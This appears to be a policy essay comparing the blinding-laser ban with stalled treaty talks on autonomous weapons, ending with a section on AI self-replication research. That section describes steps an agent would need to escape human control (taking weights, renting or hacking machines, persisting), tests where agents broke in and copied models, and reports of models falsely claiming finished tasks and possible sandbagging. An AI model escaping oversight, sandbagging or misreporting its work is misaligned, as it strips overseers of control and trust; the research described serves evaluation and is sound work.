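States will not ban all autonomous weapons if the category includes ordinary missile defences. Many governments have instead settled on a two-tier treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. The broad definition would then set only the treaty's scope, and the prohibition would apply to a smaller group of weapons within it. These governments are trying to recover what the laser negotiators had from the beginning, a narrow class of weapons that armies could give up while keeping similar equipment.

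The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and those that are unpredictable, meaning that users cannot sufficiently understand, foresee and limit their effects. It would limit what all other autonomous weapons may attack, where and for how long.

The proposal on unpredictable weapons has made more progress. A paragraph in the group's July 2026 draft prohibited using an autonomous weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as the law of war requires. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supported this paragraph and said that it reflected existing prohibitions on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. Governments could accept it, probably because they would give up only weapons that they could not lawfully use anyway.

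The draft did not prohibit weapons that target people. The ICRC proposed that states ban developing or using systems that are triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or that have a target profile representing people. The quoted wording closely follows the usual legal definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ICRC thought that in almost any realistic battle such weapons would pose a significant risk of unlawful killings, including of soldiers who were wounded or trying to surrender. It also feared that police forces would adopt them and that armed groups would get hold of them.

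The ICRC also wanted a restriction, included in earlier drafts, that would have allowed autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Unlike a tank, a civilian bus can change status. It becomes a lawful target while it is carrying troops, but it may have gone back to carrying ordinary passengers by the time a weapon finds it.

Under the ICRC's scheme, a navy could keep its missile defence and an army its Harpy, within limits, but nobody could have the drone that picks out people. None of the six definitions produces this result by itself. The scheme also works much like the laser protocol, since the drone and the permitted weapons may have nearly the same hardware but are distinguished by what they are meant to attack.

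The proposal would still be harder to apply than the laser ban. A drone that attacks only vehicles ought to recognise people, so it can break off when civilians are nearby. The same recognition software would let it attack people if someone changed what the drone does after a match. The ICRC's wording covers weapons "designed or used" in the forbidden way, so that change would be illegal, but other governments would probably not find out until the drone had killed someone. The proposal also forbids development, which the laser protocol does not, so it would raise the problem of inspections that the delegates in Vienna avoided.

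Governments were already nervous about regulating more than use. On 3 September 2026 the chair deleted a paragraph that, according to Austria, had dealt with "manufacturing and other issues". In the United Nations transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explains that some delegations would not accept "shall", because it is treaty language, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia regretted that the draft did not address transfers. The chair mentioned neither of the ICRC's additions when he went through his main changes that day. Switzerland said it would judge the draft partly by whether it kept the two-tier logic, and thought on a first reading that it did.

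### The November 2026 compromise

The Seventh Review Conference of the CCW met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until the early hours of Saturday 21 November. The parties agreed to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, told AFP in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and that delegates had settled on "elaborate". The expert group will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028. According to Jurist, states will not decide until the drafting is finished whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

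The United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law was enough. At a September preparatory meeting for the United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties, it had said it saw no convincing case for "preventive additional restrictions or prohibitions". It added that autonomous weapons had great advantages for complying with the law of war. Türkiye, which had joined the consensus on the expert group's report, also said the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

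Most governments wanted a binding protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. Peru had favoured a ban for years, and its ambassador was to chair the conference committee on autonomous weapons. He told delegates in September that the expert group had laid a solid foundation for future work. Austria warned at the same meeting that another mandate only to deliberate would not resolve the remaining disagreements.

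Britain, France and Germany had taken more cautious positions. France and Germany proposed a political declaration in 2017, when others were already asking for a ban, and later backed the two-tier approach. In September 2026 France reminded the expert group that the group's text was not a treaty, but thought it contained enough for consensus. Britain wanted a new mandate that built on the report and could "command broad support", but did not ask for binding rules. China said it supported the continuous development of rules within the CCW and hoped for a mandate that everyone could accept.

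Campaigners called the outcome watered down, and the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. Thöni and the Swiss government considered it a significant step forward. Both judgements are reasonable. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, and the parties have not yet agreed to negotiate one. But they have agreed to write something, and they have a common text to start from. The result could still be a binding protocol, although Türkiye has stated its opposition to one. Positions can also change quickly. The United States opposed any protocol on blinding lasers in January 1995 and had accepted one by October.

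Thöni expects the drafters to work out "which weapons can be forbidden" under the law of war and which ones states can only regulate. The consensus definition of September 2026 does not distinguish between the two, and the group has until the end of 2028 to find a distinction that the United States and Russia will accept.

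## Why lasers could be banned and autonomy has not been

In November 2015 Human Rights Watch urged CCW delegates to ban autonomous weapons as their predecessors had banned blinding lasers. It wanted negotiations to start at the end of 2016 and produce a ban within a year or two. Crootof replied before the end of the month that the laser ban was a poor precedent. The negotiations never began, much as she had led readers to expect, but her reasons may still have been wrong. Landmines and incendiary weapons, which the CCW has also dealt with, help to show which of those reasons are sound.

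### The case for the precedent

Campaigners were already citing the laser ban in May 2014, when delegates received Mines Action Canada's *Lessons from Protocol IV on Blinding Laser Weapons for the Current Discussions* (2014). The paper argued that bans agreed in advance can work and do not hold back civilian technology. The negotiators in Vienna in the 1990s spent much of their time protecting rangefinders and other military lasers, so the paper was wrong to say that they had put military considerations aside because the humanitarian ones were overwhelming. Mines Action Canada itself says that limiting the ban to anti-personnel weapons allowed many of the major powers to accept it.

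Human Rights Watch identified five concerns common to the debates over blinding lasers and autonomous weapons. Critics said that both weapons went against the principles of humanity and public conscience in the Martens Clause, threatened civilians, would spread to people who ignored the law, and had an uncertain status under existing rules. The fifth concern, raised mostly by governments, was that a ban would hamper useful technology.

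The parallel between blinding lasers and autonomous weapons is weakest on protecting civilians, because the laser ban mainly protects soldiers. Human Rights Watch quotes several governments that spoke in Vienna about sparing civilians, but the conference was called to deal with landmines. Human Rights Watch acknowledges in a footnote that Mexico was referring to both landmines and lasers.

The two cases are more alike in their efforts to protect useful technology. Sweden, the laser ban's oldest supporter, assured other governments in 1994 that it had no wish to restrict laser technology as such, which "would not be acceptable to any modern military force". Armies kept laser-guided weapons, and surgeons now use lasers to correct eyesight. Human Rights Watch's proposed ban on fully autonomous weapons would similarly cover research only if the technology could serve no other purpose, or if its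 developers explicitly intended it for such weapons. This test depends on what the technology is designed for, so a company could get round it by describing its target-recognition software as an aid to human operators.

Human Rights Watch conceded that blinding lasers are one type of weapon while fully autonomous weapons are a broad class, and that autonomy might transform warfare in a way lasers would not have. It concluded that these differences made a ban on autonomous weapons more pressing. Crootof objected that it had not considered how they would affect governments' willingness to give the weapons up. Both could be right, since a weapon's potential to transform warfare may make a ban more urgent and also make governments less likely to agree to one.

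### Crootof's twelve conditions

Crootof based her reply on two historical studies. In her own, she had looked for characteristics that successful bans shared. In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (2015), Sean Watts, a law professor and US Army reserve lawyer, also examined failures, from the medieval church's ban on the crossbow to attempts to restrict nuclear weapons. Crootof combined the results into twelve conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed. She found that only one, the interest of campaign groups, favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. The others were irrelevant or inconclusive, or suggested that a ban would fail.

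The table compares her judgements on autonomous weapons with her views on lasers, or with the history of the protocol where she gave none.

| Condition favouring a ban | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons, according to Crootof |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon is ineffective | Partly; useful, but not uniquely so | No |
| Other means achieve a similar result | Yes, including dazzlers | Not where a person would die or react too slowly |
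| The weapon is familiar and well understood | Yes | No |
| States have already regulated it or something similar | Only through general rules | No |
| It is unlikely to disrupt warfare or society | Yes | No |
| Armed forces have not yet integrated it | Yes | No, some are in use |
| It causes superfluous injury | Yes | Not necessarily |
| It is inherently indiscriminate | No | No |
| It is notorious enough to stir up campaigners | Yes | Yes |
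| States are committed to regulating it | Yes, by September 1995 | Not most of those developing it |
| The ban is clear and narrow | Yes | No |
| Violations can be identified | Rarely | Rarely |

Counting the rows would be misleading because several overlap. An ineffective weapon, for example, is also unlikely to disrupt warfare. The list also doesn't weight the conditions, although both scholars consider effectiveness the most important, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022). The paper separates the desire for a ban from its feasibility. Governments' desire for a ban depends on how they weigh a weapon's military value against its horribleness. Feasibility depends on whether the ban draws a clear line, whether armies can obey it in practice, whether states can verify each other's compliance, and how many countries have to agree.

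One of the twelve conditions, novelty, is doubtful. Crootof counts it against a ban, but Watts found that states accepted early rules on gas, biological weapons and bombing from the air, while resisting them for submarines and nuclear weapons. Watts cites the historian Robert O'Connell, who thought soldiers readily accept improvements on familiar weapons and tend to suppress weapons that have no obvious predecessor.

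### A clear definition

Few weapons are easier to define than an anti-personnel mine, which explodes when a person touches it or comes near. Yet the review conference that banned blinding lasers could not agree to ban mines. In May 1996 it instead adopted stricter rules on their use, including requirements that mines be detectable and that some deactivate themselves. Later that year Canada invited governments to Ottawa to begin work on a ban outside the CCW, and 122 states signed the resulting treaty in December 1997. It forbids developing, producing, stockpiling, transferring or using anti-personnel mines. By 2015 it had 162 parties, but China, India, Pakistan, Russia, the United States and both Koreas had not joined. A clear definition made the treaty easier to write, but it did not persuade the governments that had prevented a ban in the CCW.

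A poor definition can leave a loophole in a ban, as it did for incendiary weapons. Protocol III covers only munitions "primarily designed" to start fires or burn people, so an army firing white phosphorus can say its main purpose was to lay a smokescreen. The laser negotiators avoided a similar loophole by rejecting Britain's preferred word, "primarily".

But the loophole does not explain why Protocol III is so permissive about weapons it clearly covers, such as napalm, which is designed to burn. Many governments in the early 1970s wanted to ban incendiary weapons altogether, but the protocol only restricts where armies may use them. As Watts explains, it forbids attacks with air-dropped incendiaries on military targets among concentrations of civilians, and allows other incendiaries near civilians only if the target is clearly separate and the attacker takes precautions. It does not protect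 soldiers. Better wording might have brought white phosphorus under these restrictions, but it would not have turned them into a ban.

Autonomous weapons are harder to define than mines or napalm, which makes them harder to ban. Lena Trabucco, of the University of Copenhagen, calls AI weapons "too diffuse to ban outright". People can recognise a mine or a napalm bomb, but an autonomous drone may look the same as a remotely controlled one, so campaigners have trouble showing the public what they want to forbid.

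### Military value and substitutes

According to Watts, a weapon can be effective in two ways. It can help to win a war outright, as nuclear weapons did against Japan, or it can reach enemies whom other weapons cannot. A flamethrower does the second, because burning fuel can go round corners and into bunkers. A laser beam travels in a straight line, so it reaches only targets that a rifle or other direct-fire weapon could also hit. Wind and gravity do not deflect it, which makes aiming easier but does not give an army a new ability. Watts thinks this difference largely explains why states kept incendiary weapons and gave up blinding lasers.

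Autonomy lets armed forces attack targets they might not reach with remotely controlled weapons. An operator flying an armed drone by remote control needs a radio link, which the enemy can jam, and time to see a target and respond. A drone that chooses its own targets can keep attacking after the link fails. For such reasons, Crootof called autonomous weapons uniquely effective where a person could not survive or react quickly enough.

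Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, found that autonomous weapons had some characteristics that favour regulation and others that work against it. On balance he thought a widely ratified treaty unlikely in the immediate future, mainly because the weapons' effectiveness was uncertain. He and Crootof held different views of the weapons' value but made similar forecasts. This is plausible because a government that does not know how useful a weapon will be has reason to keep its options open.

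Much of that uncertainty has gone. By 2023 Ukraine was reportedly using drones that could attack without human oversight. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* observes that few states are willing to ban capabilities they increasingly see as the future of warfare.

Landmines are the hardest case for an explanation based on military value. Armies had used them widely and thought them effective, yet most governments gave them up. Campaigners helped change how mines were judged militarily as well as morally. In 1996, for example, the ICRC published a study questioning the tactical worth of anti-personnel mines, which can also injure an army's own soldiers and restrict its movements. Watts accepts that patient lobbying can overcome the resistance his theory predicts.

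The ban on landmines won support mainly among governments that could manage without them, and some of those have since reconsidered. In her Lieber Institute article, Natalie Nunn notes that several European states announced or pursued plans in 2025 to leave the mine treaty, as they became more anxious about their security. Governments evidently revise their judgement of a weapon's military value when they feel threatened.

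A successful ban does not prove that the weapon was useless, so that judgment needs separate evidence. There is some for lasers, since senior American officers showed little support for blinding before the treaty talks began. The Army's plans to buy laser rifles suggest that the weapon had some value, but apparently not enough for the Pentagon to defend it.

### An injury to condemn

Campaigners against lasers could describe a single injury that everyone could imagine. Watts quotes a researcher, blinded by accident in a laboratory, who heard a "distinct popping sound" as the beam hit his eye and then saw streams of blood. Supporters of a ban pointed out in 1992 that many countries still executed criminals but none blinded them as a punishment. Allowing lasers that kill while banning lasers that blind is still a contradiction, but the comparison shows that criminal punishment contained a similar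 one.

Watts also found that states are more willing to ban weapons whose wounds military hospitals cannot treat with their usual methods. Lasers met this condition because surgeons could not repair the damaged retina. Autonomous weapons generally fire ordinary bullets or explosives, so they cause the same injuries as weapons whose targets are chosen by a person.

A 2020 academic comparison of the campaigns against lasers, landmines and autonomous weapons treats this as a serious handicap. It examines how each campaign presented the issue, which people and governments it mobilised, and which institution it worked through. The campaign against autonomous weapons mobilised support well, with 160 member organisations in 66 countries and the backing of Human Rights Watch and a UN Secretary-General.

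The campaign had more trouble with its message. The phrase "killer robots" attracted attention but made the weapons sound like science fiction, an impression that had also held up a laser ban in the 1980s. Campaigners also relied heavily on the claim that machines could not tell civilians from soldiers, which becomes a weaker argument as the machines improve. The comparison therefore recommends arguing that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is, and asking for a duty of human control instead of a ban.

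The dignity argument has the advantage that better software can't refute it. But campaigners can't illustrate it with a photograph, and a government can accept it while insisting that its own weapons are under human control.

Photographs of victims also have limited influence on whether governments ban a weapon. Pictures of burned Vietnamese children made napalm notorious, and the UN General Assembly deplored its use in 1972, but the CCW left it legal against soldiers eight years later. Pictures of people who had lost limbs to landmines helped produce a ban, but only governments willing to do without mines joined it. Visible injuries give governments a reason to act, but seem to persuade them less when they think they need the weapon.

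### Fear that the weapons would spread

The ICRC told the Vienna conference that blinding lasers would cost no more than an ordinary rifle and that companies were about to export them on a large scale. The UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, warned that terrorists might acquire them. According to Human Rights Watch, such warnings helped convince armed forces that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon than if everybody did.

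People have raised much the same fear about autonomous weapons. In July 2015, more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter predicting that these weapons would become the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" because they required no expensive or rare materials. Since this fear was present in both debates, it cannot by itself explain why only one led to a ban.

The fear of proliferation can lead a government to seek a ban on one weapon and to start building another, probably depending on what its army would lose by not having the weapon. An army without blinding lasers can still fight one that has them, with its existing guns and missiles. If both sides acquired the lasers, both would have more blinded soldiers and neither would gain much. An army without autonomous weapons might be at a serious disadvantage against an enemy whose drones kept working under jamming. Human Rights Watch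 itself expected an arms race in autonomous weapons, because most states would want to keep up with their enemies.

It also matters whether governments can detect cheating. Scharre and Lamberth argue that in wartime, armies obey restrictions because they fear retaliation, and hardly at all because they fear criticism. A government cannot easily threaten to retaliate if it doesn't know that its enemy's drones have begun choosing their own targets. Violations of the laser protocol would also be hard to prove, but an undetected violation would affect the outcome of a battle less than undetected autonomous targeting would.

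### American consent and the choice of forum

The American reversal in September 1995 removed the main obstacle to consensus on lasers and allowed the protocol to get through the CCW. The Pentagon's reasons for changing its mind included the weapon's limited military value and pressure from campaigners.

A similar reversal would achieve less today because Russia and Türkiye also oppose a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, and a ban is harder to agree on when it needs the consent of several reluctant governments.

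Supporters of the mine treaty negotiated outside the CCW without waiting for such consent. They allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority and gave full voting rights only to states that endorsed a ban. The United States, an early critic of landmines, did not join. Uppsala University (2026) recommends a similar approach to autonomous weapons, based on the Oslo process that produced the ban on cluster munitions. Willing governments would set a goal and a deadline, include campaign groups and decide by vote. Uppsala accepts that the largest military powers would not be bound at first, but expects the standards to spread.

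The 2020 comparison argued that it was too soon to take the issue out of the CCW, because only 30 states were then calling for a ban and no government had taken the lead as Canada had on landmines and Norway on cluster munitions. It recommended challenging the consensus rule within the CCW instead. But the number of supporters may not have been a good guide, since only 25 states had backed a declaration on cluster munitions before Norway began its own process. By November 2026, 98 states supported a binding protocol on autonomous weapons or were open to one.

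A separate treaty would still achieve less for autonomous weapons than the mine treaty did for landmines. Many governments that joined the mine treaty had stockpiles to destroy and minefields to clear, so it did a great deal of good without the major powers. If the main developers of autonomous weapons stayed out, a treaty could stop its members from buying the weapons and might make their use less respectable, but it would not restrict the largest programmes.

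### The moment before production

A different explanation is timing. In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied the control of technology, described a dilemma. A new technology is easy to control early on, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are clear, control has become slow and expensive. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2019), a blog post that does not represent the organisation's official position, proposes a way out. It argues that support for a ban will be strongest in a "viability window", when governments expect a battle-ready weapon soon but nobody has used it.

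Blinding lasers fit this account well, because governments that had dismissed them as science fiction took them seriously once two such weapons were close to production. But the negotiation also depended on a conference called to deal with landmines, so we cannot tell from this case how much the prospect of production would have achieved if no suitable meeting had already been scheduled.

The history of incendiary weapons also gives some support for acting early. At the League of Nations disarmament conference in the 1930s, Britain proposed a ban on their use, production and stockpiling, which every state there reportedly supported. The conference collapsed, armies then burned whole cities in the Second World War, and by 1980 governments would agree only to restrictions. Landmines are a counterexample, since most states banned them after decades of use.

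It is unclear whether autonomous weapons ever had a viability window. In November 2015, Human Rights Watch wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist and were "years, not decades, away". That same month, Crootof wrote that autonomous weapons were already in use. They disagreed partly because Human Rights Watch meant weapons without meaningful human control, while Crootof meant any weapon able to select and engage targets independently. If a government cannot tell whether a weapon exists, it cannot tell whether its production is imminent. A weak definition therefore makes a ban harder to draft and deprives campaigners of a moment when everyone can see that time is running out.

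In a seminar at Oxford University, Neil Renic distinguished between rules made before a weapon is used, while it is new and not yet widespread, and after it has been widely used for a long time. A rule on autonomous weapons that attack people would probably now belong in the second group. Support for a treaty has not collapsed as these weapons have come into use, but the governments developing them have not become more willing to give them up.

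### How far definition and military value explain the difference

Military value explains more than ease of definition does. Landmines and napalm were both easy to identify, but the CCW could not ban either because important members wanted to keep them. Events in 2026 provided a rough test of this for autonomous weapons. In September the CCW's parties accepted a working description of these weapons, but in November, with American and Russian interests unchanged, they still could not agree to negotiate a treaty.

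The test is rough because the September description covers far more than anyone proposes to ban, so governments that accepted it still did not know what they might have to give up. Definition affects the outcome because the wording of a ban determines which weapons an army would lose, and so helps determine how much the ban would weaken it.

The laser negotiators found wording that required armies to give up little, because permanent blindness contributed little to the jobs they wanted lasers to do. With autonomy, the feature that people object to is often the one that armies want. Critics object that no person chooses the target, but this is also what allows a weapon to react in a fraction of a second or continue without a radio link. Better drafting can exempt missile defences and other uses that few people object to, but the weapons still covered by the ban would be just as useful to armies.

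### What one success can prove

The laser protocol shows that a preventive ban is possible even under the consensus rule, and that states can outlaw one application of a technology while keeping the others. Nearly all of the favourable conditions were present at once, so this case cannot show which of them were necessary. It is also not an independent test of Crootof's list. She derived her conditions from successful bans, so it is not surprising that the most successful preventive ban meets most of them.

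Autonomous weapons are a better test, since most of their history in the CCW came after she wrote. Her main forecast has held for eleven years, but this only modestly supports her reasons. Scharre and Lamberth note that arms control is "the exception rather than the rule", so anyone who predicts that a proposed ban will fail will usually be right.

Crootof also suggested, more specifically, that states might regulate weapons they would not prohibit. Watts had likewise accepted that a weapon could be hard to ban but still open to limits on its use. Crootof agreed with Human Rights Watch that the CCW should set up an expert group, which it did. Many governments now favour a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the others.

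Her judgement about states' commitment needs updating. Many governments are now ready to negotiate on the expert group's text, although the most important developers are not among those pushing for a treaty. The twelve conditions are also limited because they describe a weapon only at the time of a ban. The withdrawals from the mine treaty show that states may leave a ban later, when the threats they face change.

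The biggest change since 2015 is that the proposed ban has become much narrower. Crootof assessed a ban on all autonomous weapons. Nunn defends the laser ban as a precedent for prohibiting only systems that select and engage human targets without meaningful human control, while strictly regulating other autonomous functions. She thinks governments should agree on this before battlefield use makes such systems normal.

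Several of the twelve conditions look more favourable for this proposal. Navies could keep their missile defences, the clearest case of a task too fast for people. Armies would have a substitute, because they could still attack soldiers with remotely controlled drones. Weapons that target people also alarm the public most. But the proposal relies on the disputed phrase "meaningful human control", and violations would still be hard to detect.

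The substitute is also least reliable where fighting is most intense. Nunn's rule would require a drone that is searching for soldiers to stop attacking them if the enemy jams its radio link, which is when its owner has the strongest military reason to let it continue.

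## What autonomous replication is and what tests of it show

As with autonomous weapons, it is hard to say whether autonomous replication already exists, because people define it differently. Since December 2024, several research teams have reported AI agents that made working copies, but the teams differ over what an agent must copy, and what obstacles it must overcome, for this to count as replication. Anyone drafting a ban would have to settle both points.

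### The four parts of replication

In April 2025 a team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published a set of tests for autonomous replication. *RepliBench*, by Black, Stickland and colleagues, identifies four things an agent would have to do to spread across the internet by itself.

To replicate autonomously, an agent running on its developer's servers must get the model's weights, which the developer may have encrypted. It must also get computers or the money to rent them. It must then install the weights on those computers, along with the software that turns a model into an agent, and start the copy running. Finally, the copy must keep its access to the machines and stay out of human control for long periods.

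Black and colleagues found these parts by adapting fault tree analysis, a method in which safety engineers work backwards from an accident to the faults that could combine to cause it. The team worked backwards from a successful replication, dividing each ability until the pieces were small enough to test. They ended up with 86 tasks in 20 families.

In one task, an agent opens an account with a cloud company, which rents out computers over the internet. In others, it tries to copy model weights past security measures of varying strength, or to pass the kind of identity check that banks use. A family of tasks called Recursive Replication comes closest to testing the whole process. The agent has to set up copies of itself across a network of machines, and the testers then check whether a copy can do the same. The team ran all the tasks in a sealed environment and simulated outside services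 where it could.

### What failing and passing can prove

In an accompanying blog post, AISI's *RepliBench*, the team makes the modest claim that a model unable to do all the tasks probably cannot replicate by itself. If each task tests a necessary ability, lacking one is enough to prevent replication. A developer could use such a result in a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough to release, to show that the model cannot replicate by itself.

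Passing every part of a test separately does not show that an agent could replicate autonomously, because it would also have to do the steps in order, recover from its own mistakes and avoid notice throughout. The chance of failure also grows with each step. An agent that succeeds at each of four steps 80 per cent of the time will complete all four only about 41 per cent of the time, if its failures are independent.

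The inference from failure also has weak points. The team says it holds "under the model we are considering", meaning for the routes to replication the team thought of. An agent that cannot pass an identity check will have trouble renting a server honestly, but it does not need to if it can break into one. A safety case that relied on the identity check would therefore provide little assurance about a model that is good at hacking.

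A model may also fail because it did not try. During the tests, some models reported finishing tasks they had never started. Others noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to go on, or left out parts that seemed ethically dubious. Researchers also worry about sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. AISI later searched more than 2,700 records of its own test runs and found no cases of models reasoning about sandbagging, although models can sandbag when told to.

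### Results on the separate parts

Black and colleagues tested five models. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the American company Anthropic, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families. On the hardest versions of the tasks, this was true in nine families.

This measure is generous, because a model that succeeds in only 7 per cent of single attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. It suits tasks that an agent can repeat with little risk, such as filling in a sign-up form. It suits taking the model's weights less well, because a developer that catches the agent doing so is unlikely to allow nine more attempts.

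The models were good at using cloud companies' websites, renting machines of the right size and making cryptocurrency payments. They could write programs that spread by themselves and copy weights out past simple security. But they all failed the identity check, and they struggled to set up copies that would keep running reliably. Black and colleagues concluded that none of the five models was a credible threat, but that models could soon gain the ability if they improved in the weak areas or had human help with them.

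AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks how fast models improved on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model of early 2023 had a success rate of less than 5 per cent. By the summer of 2025, two models had exceeded 60 per cent.

The second figure, 60 per cent, is an average over separate, simplified tasks, not the chance that a model would replicate. The models did best on the early steps, obtaining money and computers, and worst on installing copies and keeping them running, so a model could get a respectable average without ever producing a copy that lasted. AISI thought that models were still unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The trend is better evidence than the scores themselves, because the same simplifications applied to the old and new models.

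### The Fudan experiments

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had already tested the copying process as a whole. In December 2024 they reported on agents built from two open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights. The agent using Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable values in a model), copied itself in five of ten trials. The one using Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with 72 billion, did so in nine of ten.

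A trial counted as a success if the agent, without human help, created a separate system that could do the same things and kept running. The researchers announced that AI had crossed a red line, meaning a limit that its proposers want nobody to cross. In March 2025 they reported that 11 of 32 AI systems had succeeded. Some of the 11 used models with only 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer.

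Critics objected that the set-up was too easy. The researchers had supplied two of the four parts, the model's weights and hardware that could run them, so the agent only had to copy files, start programs, find a free network port and correct its errors. Nobody was trying to remove the copy. Critics also found gaps in the statistics, and ten trials are too few to give a precise rate.

These objections are sound, but they concern only how important the result is. The agents did make working copies. A model from 2024 succeeded nine times out of ten, while AISI found a year later that much stronger models struggled to install copies. This is probably because AISI's tasks were harder, since an agent had to work across several machines and leave behind copies that could repeat the process. Both groups were testing "replication", but a model could be good at one version and poor at the other.

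### Breaking in first

In later tests, agents had to break into another computer before they could copy anything to it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a May 2026 paper from Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, California, describes tests on deliberately vulnerable machines. An agent succeeded if it broke in and started a model there, along with a copy of its own instructions and software.

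Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 81 per cent of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33 per cent. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, had succeeded only about 5 per cent of the time, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. Among open-weight models, a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters succeeded in 6 to 19 per cent of attempts and one with 27 billion in 33 per cent, so size was a poor guide to success. A successful copy could go on to attack another machine.

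Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, describes a prototype AI agent that is a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. Researchers from the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and other institutions built it around an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single data-centre chip. The worm runs the model on machines it has captured, so it can operate without paying for computers or having an account that an AI company could close.

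The worm also shows how failures at each stage compound. It found weaknesses in about 80 per cent of cases, exploited about 53 per cent of those, and copied itself in 88 per cent of the cases where it had got in, so a complete attack succeeded about 37 per cent of the time. The copying rate would probably have been lower if the researchers had not given the worm ready-made tools for that step. But several copies could attack the same machine independently, and one might succeed where another had failed. David Lie, a Toronto professor who was not directly involved, called the work a "wake-up call" in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*.

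### Replication on cheap devices

Models of this size normally need expensive hardware, most of which is in data centres where staff can find it and switch it off. In October 2026, two Anthropic researchers, Zhou and Freeman, estimated in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be only months away from replicating on household devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes.

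In one of the three main experiments, a model with 9 billion parameters had to get itself running on unfamiliar hardware, and succeeded on eight of nine types. In another, a 26-billion-parameter model ran across 15 cheap TV boxes, but produced only 0.39 tokens a second. (A token is a fragment of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word.) A replicator running at that speed would take about 43 minutes to write a 750-word plan.

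The third experiment tested the whole copying cycle on eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices behind a firewall. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to complete the cycle, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. RepliBench had warned that a model might pass tests of the individual steps and still fail to complete the whole process.

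The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes the limits of this work. The imitation devices did not ask for a login, so the researchers regard the result as an upper bound on real success. The devices were also too small to run GLM-5.2, so the model directing the copying stayed on a separate server throughout. The researchers expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if past rates of improvement continue, but call this a rough estimate.

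Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux software project, concluded from this that the experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. He is right that the model that did the reasoning never left its original server, and switching that server off would have stopped the spread. The experiments show that each obstacle to a small model replicating itself is lower than most people would have supposed. But the forecast depends on a small model overcoming all of them at once, which none had yet done.

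### Which copy is the "self"

Palisade Research had to make a related compromise in its tests of Claude and GPT, where the agents copied the weights of a Qwen model instead of their own. A company such as Anthropic keeps its models' weights on its own servers, and a model working through the company's service can't access them. Claude Opus 4.6 launched a working Qwen agent in 81 per cent of attempts.

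Using Qwen's weights instead of the agent's own hardly matters for a test of skill, because transferring and starting a large model takes much the same work whoever made it. An agent that can install Qwen's weights could probably install its own if it had them. But the figure is misleading as a forecast of how such an agent would spread, because the copy has to make the next attack with Qwen's abilities. If the copy succeeded 33 per cent of the time, as the best Qwen model did in the tests, the chance of getting two machines in a row would be about 27 per cent, compared with 66 per cent if every copy were as good as the original.

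An agent might also copy itself without copying the model's weights. Many agents consist of a small program that sends text to a model on a company's servers and carries out the replies. These agents differ in their written instructions and their memory, which is a record of earlier work. An agent could copy both to another computer and have the copy call the same hosted model. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay posted online, contrasts this with stealing weights, which is hard partly because the files are large. A model with 122 billion parameters takes up about 244 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while instructions and memory might fit in an email.

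The new copy would need somewhere to run. Moltbunker is a project for running agents on computers that no human directly controls. According to the essay, it is probably a cryptocurrency scam, but a working version could plausibly appear within a year.

| Case | How the agent gets the new machine | What runs there |
|---|---|---|
| Fudan | The researchers provide the hardware | The agent's own model |
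| Palisade Research, open-weight models | By breaking in | The agent's own model, instructions and software |
| Palisade Research, Claude and GPT | By breaking in | A Qwen model with the agent's instructions and software |
| The worm described by Clark | By breaking in | The worm's own model, if the machine is powerful enough |
| Zhou and Freeman | Through devices that need no login | Not the directing model, which stays on its server |
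| *Personality Self-Replicators* | By finding somewhere to host a small program | The agent's instructions and memory; the weights stay with the company |

The Claude and GPT tests count as self-replication if an agent's self is its instructions and memory, but not if it is the weights. The same is true of copying an agent's memory. Neither definition is obviously wrong. People who use agents tend to think of an agent as the thing that remembers their projects, and may expect it to survive a change of model. Engineers tend to identify an AI system with its weights, since these determine what it can do.

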